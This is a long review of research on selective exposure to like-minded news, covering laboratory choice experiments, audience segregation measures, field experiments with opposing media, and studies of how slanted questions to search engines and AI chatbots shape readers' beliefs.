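In the first experiment, respondents learned that the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office had analysed a Democratic plan for a $15 minimum wage. The office estimated that the plan would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The Boston Herald had published two articles, one that reported both figures and one that reported only the job losses. Half of the respondents learned about the first article and half about the second. All could then sign up for a real weekly newsletter of the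 Herald's articles on economic policy.

The second experiment tested slant to the left in the same way, using a Republican healthcare plan that was estimated to cut the deficit by more than $100 billion and leave over 20 million more people uninsured. One Herald article gave both figures, while another mentioned only the uninsured.

| Voters | Sign-ups when told of balanced reporting | Change when told of right-wing slant | Change when told of left-wing slant |
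|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 18.1% (first experiment) | −8.6 points | −2.6 points, not significant |
| Trump | 19.1% (second experiment) | +0.5 points, not significant | −5.2 points |

Voters on both sides considered the newsletter less accurate when they knew of a slant, even one that favoured their own party. Voters who cared only about accuracy should have signed up less when there was a slant in either direction, while those who wanted only confirmation should have signed up more when the slant favoured their side. Neither happened, and Chopra and colleagues estimate that the two motives matter about equally. Trust alone therefore can't explain why people stay with congenial news. But respondents were judging one newspaper from one article, and the estimate could be different for an outlet they had followed for years.

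The two experiments used different laws and different omissions, so the slants may not have been equally strong. The larger drop among Biden voters therefore doesn't show that they are less tolerant of opposing news than Trump voters.

### Newer tests with other kinds of text

Recent experiments have extended the finding beyond opinion articles and news reports. In *Can Fictional Stories Beat the Congeniality Bias?*, Appel, Gabel and colleagues found that people preferred stories that matched their attitudes, whether the stories were reportage or short fiction. The preference was stronger when the story had a positive message.

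Wimmer (2026) concludes that people may be more willing to consider a challenge to their beliefs in an expository text, which explains a subject directly, than in a narrative. In one experiment with 220 participants, those who picked the expository text mainly wanted comprehensive information, while those who picked the narrative cared more about having an emotional experience.

People may choose health information differently. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* reports that people facing a suggested threat to their health chose reassuring material, perhaps even when it conflicted with their own opinion. The researchers call this conclusion tentative. In Hillman's experiments, by contrast, participants accepted gloomier reading to have their views supported. People who ask about a worrying symptom may therefore want reassurance more than agreement.

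### How the list shapes the choice

Many experiments limit how many articles participants can take, and the limit can create much of the preference for articles they agree with. Fischer and colleagues (2005) found a preference of 1.00 among participants who had a limit and −0.20 among those who could take as many as they liked. Someone who can read only two articles may leave out an opposing one for lack of room rather than out of dislike. People also have limited time outside the laboratory, but no experimenter sets how many articles they can read.

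Few of these experiments let people ignore politics. *Better Informed or Stay Naïve?* (Guo, Chen and Lu, 2024) distinguishes choosing entertainment over news from choosing like-minded news over opposing news. The first choice may matter more. Suppose 80 of 100 people pick an article about football, and the rest choose between two political articles at the rate in the meta-analysis. About 13 would read their own side and 7 the other, so about 93 would miss the opposing argument, 80 of them because they chose football. Even in the newsletter experiments, where signing up was free, more than 80% of people declined the balanced version.

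Participants also usually know which side an article takes before they reject it, because the title or source shows it. In Garrett's study, the slant people expected from the headline and excerpt affected which stories they selected, but had almost no correlation with how long they read them. In daily life, an opposing argument can appear halfway through a neutral-looking article, or in a chatbot's answer to a practical question. Experiments with clearly labelled articles can't show whether people would stop reading at that point.

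Most laboratory sessions involve only one set of choices. If someone picked one article a day from balanced pairs and chose their own side 66% of the time, they would read about 20 congenial and 10 opposing articles in a month, but that rate may change over time. Frey noted in a review that selectivity weakens over the course of an experiment, perhaps because people have had enough support by then. Over months, selectivity could instead grow if each congenial article made the next opposing one look less credible.

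## What people read and watch in daily life, and what opposing news does to them

Researchers track volunteers' browsing and television viewing, sometimes for years, to learn what people choose at home, where nobody arranges balanced pairs of articles for them. They score each source by the politics of its audience. These records show how often people come across the other side's news, but not how it affects them. To measure that, researchers run field experiments in which they change part of some people's usual news for weeks or months, then compare their views with those of people whose news was left alone.

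### How separate the two sides' audiences are

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, took a measure called the *isolation index* from research on racial segregation. An outlet's conservative share is the percentage of its visits that come from conservatives, counting only people who call themselves conservative or liberal. The index is the average conservative share of the outlets that conservatives visit, minus the average for the outlets that liberals visit:

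S = Σ (Cⱼ/C × Cⱼ/Vⱼ) − Σ (Lⱼ/L × Cⱼ/Vⱼ)

Cⱼ and Lⱼ are the conservative and liberal visits to outlet j, Vⱼ is their sum, and C and L are the totals for all outlets. The index is 0 if every outlet has the same mix of visitors, and 1 (100 points) if no outlet has visitors from both sides.

Suppose a country has two news sites with 100 visits a day each. Conservatives make 60 of the visits to one site and 40 of the visits to the other, and liberals make the rest. Conservatives' visits are to sites with an average conservative share of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%. For liberals' visits, the average is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%. The index is the difference, 4 points. If the sites' visits split 90 to 10 instead of 60 to 40, the averages would be 82% and 18%, and the index would be 64 points.

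The index can therefore be low even when people clearly prefer their own side. If people in this country chose their own side's site 66% of the time, which is about the rate in laboratory studies that offer a choice between two articles, the index would be only about 10.

Gentzkow and Shapiro found that on American news websites in 2009, the average conservative's exposure to conservatives was 60.6%, similar to that of someone who read only USA Today's website. The average liberal's exposure to conservatives was 53.1%, similar to that of someone who read only CNN's. The difference between the two figures gives their index of 7.5.

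| Setting | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Magazines | 4.7 |
| Local newspapers | 4.8 |
| News websites | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Workplaces | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhoods | 18.7 |
| Families | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

The figures for magazines and local newspapers come from The Journalist's Resource's summary of the version published in 2011. In the 2010 working paper, they were 2.9 and 4.1.

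By this measure, people's friends and relatives were much more politically uniform than their news. The comparison is rough because the figures for workplaces, neighbourhoods, families and friends come from survey respondents' estimates of how many people they knew were strongly liberal or conservative. These estimates leave out everyone with milder views, which may exaggerate the separation. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025), which links voter files for 180 million Americans to Twitter data, also argues that people who blame social media for echo chambers overlook the ones offline.

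Gentzkow and Shapiro give two reasons why segregation online was low. People did most of their reading on a few large sites with mixed audiences, and the top four received more than half of all visits. People who visited extreme sites also tended to read a lot of other news. For example, visitors to the site of Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host, were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the New York Times site.

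Large sites dominated partly because reporting is expensive, which makes it hard to give a small audience its own version of every story. In 2010, Gentzkow and Shapiro wrote that no computer program could turn a story with a liberal slant into a conservative account of the same facts. Language models can now do this in seconds, so cost may no longer limit segregation as it did in 2009.

The index counts everyone who visits a site as having seen the same thing, though conservatives might read a newspaper's editorials while liberals read its news pages. It also describes the average visit, not the range of individual media diets. *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (Guess, 2021) examined that range. It used browsing records from volunteers and scored each website by the politics of the Facebook users who shared its articles, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's account of an earlier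 version. The average score of the sites a person visited shows the slant of their diet. The distributions of these averages for Democrats and Republicans overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and roughly 50% in 2016.

Both figures are well below the 86% overlap calculated earlier for laboratory ratings of single articles. A diet adds up many choices, so a slight lean in each one is easier to see in the total. Even so, the earlier version found that most people's diets clustered near the centre, whichever party they supported. A small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites.

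### The minority with one-sided diets

Americans get far more of their news from television than from websites, and one-sided news diets are more common on television. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) used 2016 to 2019 records from the audience research company Nielsen, covering about 85,000 television viewers and 60,000 web users in an average month. A person counted as segregated in a given month if at least half of their news time went to partisan sources on one side. On average, 17% of Americans met this definition through television and about 4% through websites.

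These figures depend on which sources count as partisan. The 17% comes from counting both CNN and MSNBC as left-wing channels. If only MSNBC counts as left-wing, and people are counted only if they spend at least three-quarters of their news time on partisan sources, the television figure falls to 8.6%. The web figure falls to about 1% under similarly strict rules.

Cable television can have a low isolation index even though many viewers have one-sided diets, because the two measures capture different things. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's data, a fifth of the Fox News audience was liberal, which lowers the index. Muise and colleagues count a person who watches only Fox News as segregated, whoever else is watching. The two datasets are also about a decade apart.

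Only about one in four people with a one-sided diet of television news kept it for six months. For web news, it was about one in 20. Muise and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the population is in a long-lasting television echo chamber. Their data leave out smartphones, radio and news read directly on social media, so the figure for all media could be different.

A small minority can still account for much of the partisan news people consume. Suppose that of 100 people, 50 read no political news. Another 40 read ten political articles a month each, half of them from each side, and the remaining 10 read 100 each, 90 of them from their own side. Together they read 1,400 articles, of which 1,100, or 79%, are from the reader's own side. Measured by articles, political reading is mostly one-sided, even though 90% of the people don't have a one-sided diet.

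In the data of Muise and colleagues, the viewers with the most partisan television diets made up 21% of the population but watched 64% of all minutes of television news. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, Guess estimated that perhaps 10% of social media users live in ideological bubbles, while the rest either have a healthier mix or pay little attention to politics.

### What platforms show and what users choose

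Records of visits can't show whether a person passed over the other side's news or never had the chance to see it. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities with a browser extension that saved the search results shown to participants. They compared these results with the links participants followed and with all the news sites participants visited, through a search or otherwise. Each site had a score from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did). The table shows the gap in average scores between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

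| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in Google's search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News results that participants followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap in search results in 2020 was about as large as the difference between the Washington Post and the New York Times. The gap in all sites visited that year was close to the difference between Fox News and Breitbart, which is further right. Participants' demographics and search terms largely explained the small gap in what Google showed them. Even after allowing for search terms, strong Republicans followed links to more right-leaning sources than independents did. Strong Democrats showed no similar difference from independents.

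Most of the narrowing in this study came from users. The samples were small, with search results from 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020, and the participants had agreed to install tracking software. A search engine also lets users choose from a list, while an assistant that writes a single answer makes much of that choice for them, so these results can't show how far apart an assistant's users would end up.

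The evidence on social media is more mixed. Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, describes a 2015 analysis of Facebook data in which Bakshy, Messing and Adamic argued that people's own choices did more than Facebook's ranking of posts to limit the opposing news they saw from friends. But the researchers didn't change anyone's feed, and they studied only the small minority of users who had identified themselves as liberal or conservative on the site.

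Levy tested ranking more directly by randomly offering Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. Facebook then showed substantially fewer of the outlets' posts to people who had subscribed to opposing outlets than to people who had subscribed to congenial ones. This fits the definition of a filter bubble, because people had asked for the news and the algorithm held some of it back. Levy thinks the algorithm probably did this because it personalises feeds based on users' past behaviour, in which case their earlier choices contributed too.

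Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured what all active adult Facebook users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their feed content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources with opposing political leanings. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

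For the median user, only 6.9% of this content was political, or about 17 posts out of 250. Nyhan and colleagues classified posts by the politics of their source rather than by their message, so a conservative's holiday photos count as like-minded content for a conservative cousin. The figures also combine the effects of whom people befriend and how Facebook ranks posts, so they can't show how much each contributes.

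Twitter users sometimes block people with opposing politics without an algorithm being involved. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, researchers had automated accounts follow randomly chosen users. The accounts either shared the user's apparent politics, opposed them or were neutral. As the title indicates, users' blocking of opposing accounts contributed to political sorting. Being followed doesn't by itself put the follower's posts in a user's feed, so this blocking looks like selective avoidance and not just a preference for agreeable news.

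### Paying people to follow the other side

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested whether more contact with opposing views would change the views of Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They surveyed 1,652 people in October 2017 about ten policy statements. A week later, they offered a random selection $11 to follow a bot, an automated account that retweeted 24 messages a day for a month. The messages came from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side, but participants didn't know this when they accepted. Weekly surveys, which paid up to $18 more, checked whether people were reading the messages.

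Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by an average of 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.11 standard deviations. This estimate includes the 43% who turned the offer down. The estimate was 0.60 points for those who followed the bot and answered every question about its messages correctly, but only 53 Republicans did so. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could easily be due to chance.

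Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the change. It might have been the opposing arguments, seeing more politics of any kind, or a dislike of political elites. Participants were also frequent Twitter users who were paid for their attention.

Television viewers reacted differently. *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, reports a 2020 experiment with regular viewers of Fox News. The roughly 800 participants, 92% of them Republicans, reported watching an average of 14 hours of Fox News a week, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). Broockman and Kalla paid more than 300 of them to watch CNN instead for about a month. These viewers received $15 an hour for up to seven hours a week and took news quizzes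 to make sure they paid attention, according to News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022).

By the end, these viewers liked Donald Trump less than those who kept to their usual habits, and they were more supportive of voting by mail. They were also less likely to think that Fox News would discuss negative actions by Trump. But Columbia Journalism Review reports that their party identification and their attitudes on race, climate change and policing didn't change. The other changes had faded two months later.

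The largest changes came from a longer experiment in Türkiye, where the government strongly influences the main news outlets. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, recruited 4,720 people and ran the experiment for seven months in 2021 and 2022. They mostly assigned government supporters to opposition outlets and government opponents to pro-government outlets, and gave a control group no outlet. Those assigned an outlet followed it on social media, received its top headlines weekly through an app and could win rewards in monthly quizzes about its articles.

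Both groups moved towards the side whose news they received. Government supporters became 6 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for the ruling party, and government opponents became 5 points more likely to say so. Government supporters also warmed to the opposition parties but were no more likely to say they would vote for them. In a survey more than a year after the experiment, only the pro-government outlets still affected participants' attitudes to the parties. Bowles and colleagues think these outlets were more persuasive because they covered a wider range of stories.

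Less polarisation came with drawbacks in this setting. Pro-government news made people more satisfied with how democracy worked in Türkiye and reduced support for democratic principles by 0.15 standard deviations among those with weaker partisan views.

### Changing how people feel about the other side

Levy's experiment came closer to ordinary life because it didn't pay anyone to subscribe or read. In early 2018, Levy recruited people through Facebook advertisements and offered them subscriptions to up to four outlets, such as Fox News or MSNBC. About half of those who received an offer accepted at least one. Of the 37,494 people who completed the first survey, 17,635 completed a second about two months later.

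Offering people opposing outlets lowered affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations compared with offering them congenial ones. Among people who subscribed because of the offer, the estimated reduction was 0.06. The gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other party, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, narrowed by about one degree. Among Americans overall, that gap grew by 4 to 11 degrees between 1996 and 2016, depending on the survey sample. Levy found no effect on political opinions.

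Congenial news may have caused part of that difference by making people more hostile. Comparisons with people who received no offer suggest that opposing news caused most of it, but these comparisons are less reliable because more of those people completed the second survey. Bowles and colleagues mention a similar 2021 experiment by Guess and colleagues that found no effect on feelings or opinions.

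The tone of posts can matter more to these feelings than which side they come from. In an experiment on X during the 2024 US campaign, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic political posts up or down in people's feeds. Beckwith reports in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that the experiment lasted ten days and had 1,256 participants. Seeing fewer of these posts made people warmer towards the opposing party by just over 2 points out of 100, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. Nobody knows whether these changes last.

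### Changing the whole feed

In an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down in the feeds of a random half of 23,377 volunteers for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. These sources supplied 36.2% of the content this half saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group, and this half also saw less uncivil content. But none of the eight main measures of political attitudes, which included affective polarisation, extremity and belief in false claims, changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them.

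The change in political reading was smaller than these percentages suggest. People in the control group saw about 267 posts a day, 21% of them from sources on the other side, while those in the treatment group saw about 255, 28% of them from the other side. That is roughly 16 more posts a day from opposing sources. If about 7% of those were political, as in the median user's feed, the treatment added around one political post a day from the other side. Most participants also got news from television, friends and other websites.

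Meta, which owns Facebook, worked with the academics on the study but could not block the results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on X independently of the company, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts in time order from the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

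Among the 1,206 participants who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among those who already used the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party identification.

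The algorithm promoted conservative posts and led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following these accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed, which helps explain why switching it off had so little effect. The promoted posts opposed liberals' views but matched conservatives' views, so the results don't isolate the effect of opposing news. The change in views about the criminal investigations into Trump seems to have been strongest among his more loyal supporters, for whom conservative posts were hardly opposing news.

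### Why the results differ

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points out that Levy used news outlets to deliver opposing messages and Bail and colleagues used opinion leaders. A Republican may see a tweet from a Democratic politician as an attack, while a news report at least offers some information. But the bots in the Bail experiment also retweeted media organisations, and the two experiments differed in many other ways.

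Daily exposure also ranged from about one extra political post on Facebook to as much as an hour of CNN. More exposure doesn't always persuade people more. The Twitter bot delivered 24 messages a day, and Republicans moved away from the views in them. The length of exposure may also matter, since the effects of a month of CNN faded, while some effects of seven months of news in Türkiye persisted.

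The topic matters because opposing news can most easily change a belief when it contains something new. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla describe *partisan coverage filtering*, in which networks choose what to report depending on whether it helps their side. CNN covered things about Trump and the election that Fox News viewers had not heard, and their views on these subjects shifted more than their long-held views on race or climate change. The link between selective exposure and polarisation may also depend on the topic. *The Conditional Echo Chamber* (2026), a thesis based on survey and Twitter data, found that selective exposure predicted polarisation on economic inequality but not on racism, immigration or climate change. Inequality was the only one of the four topics on which the parties' language was far apart and moving further apart. The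 study didn't vary what people read, so its results show only associations.

Whether an experiment on social media finds an effect can depend on what it measures. Levy found a change in people's feelings towards the other party but not in their opinions, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found a change in opinions but not in feelings.

It also matters whether researchers add exposure or take it away. Removing like-minded posts in 2020 couldn't undo what people had learned from years of reading them. The results from X show that an algorithm's effects can persist after it is switched off. As Nyhan and colleagues point out, the lack of change in the Facebook experiment therefore doesn't prove that like-minded content has no effect.

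### How often views harden

Getting people to read opposing news has been easier than changing their minds with it. In Levy's study, about half of the people offered a subscription accepted without payment, and those given opposing outlets went on to visit the outlets' websites. In Türkiye, participants were still reading more of the other side's news at least a year after the rewards ended. Many people will evidently accept opposing news if someone offers it to them, though those who volunteer for such experiments may be more open to it than most.

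The effects on attitudes were mostly small. In the large American experiments on Facebook and X, they were around 0.1 standard deviations or less, or too small to detect. Voting intentions in Türkiye changed more, by 5 or 6 percentage points, but this followed seven months of encouragement in a country where many people had seen little of the other side's media.

Opposing news rarely hardened people's views in these tests. Only the Republicans in the Twitter experiment ended up clearly further from the views they had been shown. Fox News viewers moved towards CNN's side on some subjects, and Levy's participants became slightly less hostile. An average near zero could result from some people hardening while others soften, but Nyhan and colleagues looked for such differences in 272 comparisons between subgroups and found none that held up statistically.

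Some hardening may also be temporary. Four months into the experiment in Türkiye, government opponents who had received pro-government news felt more negative about the ruling party than the control group did. By the seventh month, they felt more positive. Bail and colleagues' experiment ended after one month, so it can't show whether the Republicans' views would have shifted back.

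## Experiments on searching with an AI: how the question shapes the answer

Ben's question about why rent control leads to housing shortages reflects what he already believes, and an answer that keeps to his premise may strengthen that belief. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, call this the narrow search effect and test it in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. The effect occurs only if people's beliefs affect how they word their searches, the system responds differently to different wordings, and people are open enough on the topic for the answer to change their minds.

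### How beliefs get into the question

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and then wrote the search term they would use to learn more about each. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated the direction of each term from 1 to 7, and any term not rated at the midpoint (4) counted as directionally narrow. According to Scientific American, one participant used "caffeine negative effects", while others used "benefits of caffeine".

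Most search terms were neutral. The share that were narrow ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic impact of coronavirus. The correlation between people's beliefs and the direction of their search terms, which would be 0 if they were unrelated and 1 if they matched perfectly, was between 0.13 and 0.24. Beliefs therefore accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in direction. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 other people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

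Few people seem to do this on purpose. Only 8% of those 713 said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed, and excluding that 8% barely changed the correlation. In the other studies that asked, 5% to 11% said the same. People may not notice or admit such a motive, but the effect doesn't depend on their having one.

Slanted questions are also common outside experiments. Of the 73 most common Google searches about caffeine, 26% were directionally narrow. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found that in real conversations with chatbots about health, about 23% of messages about treatment asked leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work rather than which drug would be best. Two clinicians reviewed 75 messages with leading questions, and each judged that more than a third asked about an inappropriate treatment.

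### What a slanted question does to beliefs

To measure the effect of wording, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, each group's beliefs leaned more toward its own search term than the other group's did.

| Topic | Narrow terms when people chose their own | Difference in beliefs after assigned terms (d) |
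|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 1.08 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.29 |
| Impact of nuclear energy | 17% | 1.39 |
| Economic impact of coronavirus | 34% | 0.50 |
| Impact of bitcoin on society | 13% | 0.69 |

A further test checked whether the wording alone had caused the difference. In it, 251 people saw the same search results about caffeine but were told that the results came from different search terms. Their beliefs did not differ, so the earlier difference must have come from what people read.

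These effects are larger than ordinary searching would produce, because everyone had to use a slanted term. In another experiment, which was closer to normal use, 751 people reported their beliefs about caffeine, then half searched with their own terms and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". People whose beliefs were one point apart before the search were, on average, 0.64 points apart afterwards if they used their own terms and 0.55 points apart if they used the broad term. The slant of people's own search terms explained only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. Beliefs mostly persisted for other reasons, which may include good ones, such as having read about caffeine before.

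The effect can still influence what people do. In a laboratory experiment, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who read about risks.

Leung and Urminsky then replaced Google's results with answers from ChatGPT 3.5. They gave 774 people an answer to one of two opposite prompts on caffeine, gas prices, crime rates or nuclear energy. Beliefs moved in the direction of the prompt on all four topics, with effects of 0.50 to 0.53 on all but caffeine. This happened even though the answers, which were mostly about one side, briefly mentioned the other. The answer about caffeine's benefits, for example, warned that too much could cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat.

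A slanted search finds slanted material only if that material is easy to find. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* reports an experiment in which some people searched the web to confirm a piece of misinformation they were inclined to believe. Their belief in it still fell, and by more than in any other group, perhaps because the results contained far more corrections than support. By contrast, caffeine has real benefits and real risks, so a search for either finds plenty of material.

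### Broadening the answer

One remedy is to make people aware of the problem. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and asked half of them beforehand how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. This reduced the gap between the two searches from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale. That is a large reduction for a single question, but about half the gap remained, and few people will think to ask themselves this before every search.

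The other remedy is to broaden the answer. In one experiment, 793 people typed their own question about how age affects mental abilities into a custom chatbot built on ChatGPT. One version was told to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced view with pros and cons. Both kept to about 250 words. People who got the balanced answers had a more positive view of ageing afterwards, averaging 3.98 against 3.40 for the other group, and the two groups rated their answers as similarly useful and relevant. A custom search engine that gave broader results on the same topic had almost the same effect.

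These experiments show that people take in additional information when they get it. If they had dismissed whatever didn't fit their views, the broader answers would have changed their beliefs little. But the reported result is a change in the average belief, which doesn't show whether optimists and pessimists about ageing moved closer together, or whether either group became more accurate. People are also fairly open to persuasion on the topics tested, and Leung and Urminsky expect broader results to have less effect on politically polarised topics.

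Broader answers can also do harm when one side is wrong. Leung and Urminsky give the example of false claims about where Barack Obama was born. Mixing in more perspectives would dilute the misinformation for people who search for it but introduce it to others who would never have seen it.

### Searching by chat instead of by keyword

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, ran what seems to be the first experiment comparing selective exposure in web search and in conversation with a language model. They had 115 Americans research a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay about it. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. For each topic, all the systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the policy, 20 opposed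 it and 9 were neutral.

Participants had to make at least three queries. For each person, the researchers took the percentage of queries that favoured the person's existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The average score was 1.5 points for web search, 15.0 for the chatbot without links and 16.2 for the one with links. Chatbot users made about 3.5 queries each, so 15 points is roughly one more query for their view than against it for every two people.

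Sharma and colleagues suggest that people write longer and more opinionated queries in a chat than in a keyword search, which leaves less room for opinion. One participant, asking about student debt, complained that American colleges were greedy and overpriced.

However, web searchers could also be selective about which results they opened. On average, they opened 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it, so 58% of these articles were supportive. Chatbot users didn't pick from a list, but, excluding neutral answers, they spent 60% of their reading time on answers that supported their view. The two measures aren't equivalent, but they suggest that the difference in queries exaggerates the difference in what people read.

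Neither system changed people's attitudes much, and chatbot users and web searchers wrote equally one-sided essays. But when participants then read two new articles, chatbot users agreed with the one that supported their view more than the opposing one by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for web searchers. Each group had only about 40 people, and the difference appeared on one measure but not on others, so the result needs repeating.

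A second experiment added chatbots biased towards or against the user's view. They retrieved only neutral documents and documents supporting one side, and had instructions to favour that side. The comparison covered 223 people, including the 75 who had used the neutral chatbots in the first experiment.

| Average result | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries favouring own view, minus opposing queries | 42.9 points | 15.6 points | 12.3 points |
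| Essay sentences favouring own view, minus opposing sentences | 51.7 points | 34.8 points | 15.6 points |
| Change in attitude towards own side (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Extra agreement with congenial article (five-point scale) | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

The agreeing chatbot made people's queries much more one-sided, while the opposing one hardly made them more balanced. This may be partly because people accept what a chatbot offers. One participant replied "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The agreeing chatbot also increased people's preference for the article that agreed with their views, but its effect on attitudes fell just short of statistical significance.

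The essays show a different pattern. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the agreeing one made essays 17 points more one-sided and the opposing one made them 19 points less, though neither difference was statistically clear. The opposing chatbot's arguments may therefore have entered people's writing without changing what they asked. People recognised that the opposing chatbot was biased, but on average they didn't rate the agreeing one as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

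A much larger study found little difference between chatbots and web search. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 UK residents research issues such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones. Researching a topic had an estimated effect of 0.26, and the two methods differed by an estimated 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Political opinions also changed by similar amounts with both methods. In a further trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to support users' existing beliefs made no detectable difference.

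The studies may disagree partly because their tasks differed. Participants in the British study investigated claims that were true or false, while those in the American study argued for or against a policy. The British results also concern people's beliefs rather than their queries, so chatbot users may have asked more slanted questions without ending up with different views. Neither study used an assistant that decides when to search the web, though such assistants are now common.

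### What newer assistants do with a slanted question

When an assistant searches the web, it usually rewrites the user's message as one or more queries, which could remove the slant. Leung and Urminsky saw an AI version of Microsoft's Bing turn "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". But Bing didn't do this consistently, and the narrow search effect reappeared when they tested it with questions about caffeine.

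Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated. ChatGPT made an average of three web queries for each message that led to a search. The words in the first query came mostly from the user's message and the earlier conversation, and later queries became more specific about dates, places and names. Amani and colleagues didn't score the queries for slant, but a query built from Ben's own words will probably keep some of his slant.

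The search engine behind the assistant matters too. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* compared Google News with a GPT-4o news search on 80,640 political queries in 11 countries. GPT-4o retrieved less relevant and more controversial articles. In an experiment with 922 people in the United States and India, those who used the GPT-4o search reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation, especially when they used a chatbot.

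That comparison didn't test ChatGPT as people normally use it. In the supplementary materials, Jaidka and Furniturewala explain that GPT-4o got its articles from a service called NewsAPI, and that the chatbot in the experiment ran on a different model, Llama 3.1. They also tried about 80 American queries with different search services. With NewsAPI, 72% of the articles GPT-4o retrieved came from the left and 22% from the right. With Bing, 35% came from the left and 57% from the right. The same model can therefore give a user very different sources for the same question, depending on which search service it uses, and the user doesn't see which one that is.

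Adding web search hasn't made answers balanced. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited "deep research" tools, which search at length before writing a report. On debate questions, GPT-5's version was one-sided 54.7% of the time and Microsoft Copilot's 94.8%. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Gemini and Google's AI Overviews sometimes took a stance on controversial questions, such as whether the military should use robots, even if both sides appeared further down. A reader could take in the main message and give little weight to the rest, as with ChatGPT's caveats about caffeine.

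The effect of a prompt also depends on whether the user asks for one side or only mentions a view. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to basic physics. Each prompt began with a belief and ended with a yes-or-no question. Half also included an instruction to focus on reasons either for or against the belief.

When a question came with an instruction to support or challenge the user's view, the answer matched the requested direction between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the topic. A model unaffected by the instructions would score 50%, because it would give the same answer to both versions of a question. If the instructions changed its answer in half of such pairs, and never in the wrong direction, it would score 75%. When the user stated a belief but gave no instruction, answers agreed with the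 belief between 43% and 57% of the time, and the rate was significantly above 50% on only four of the ten topics.

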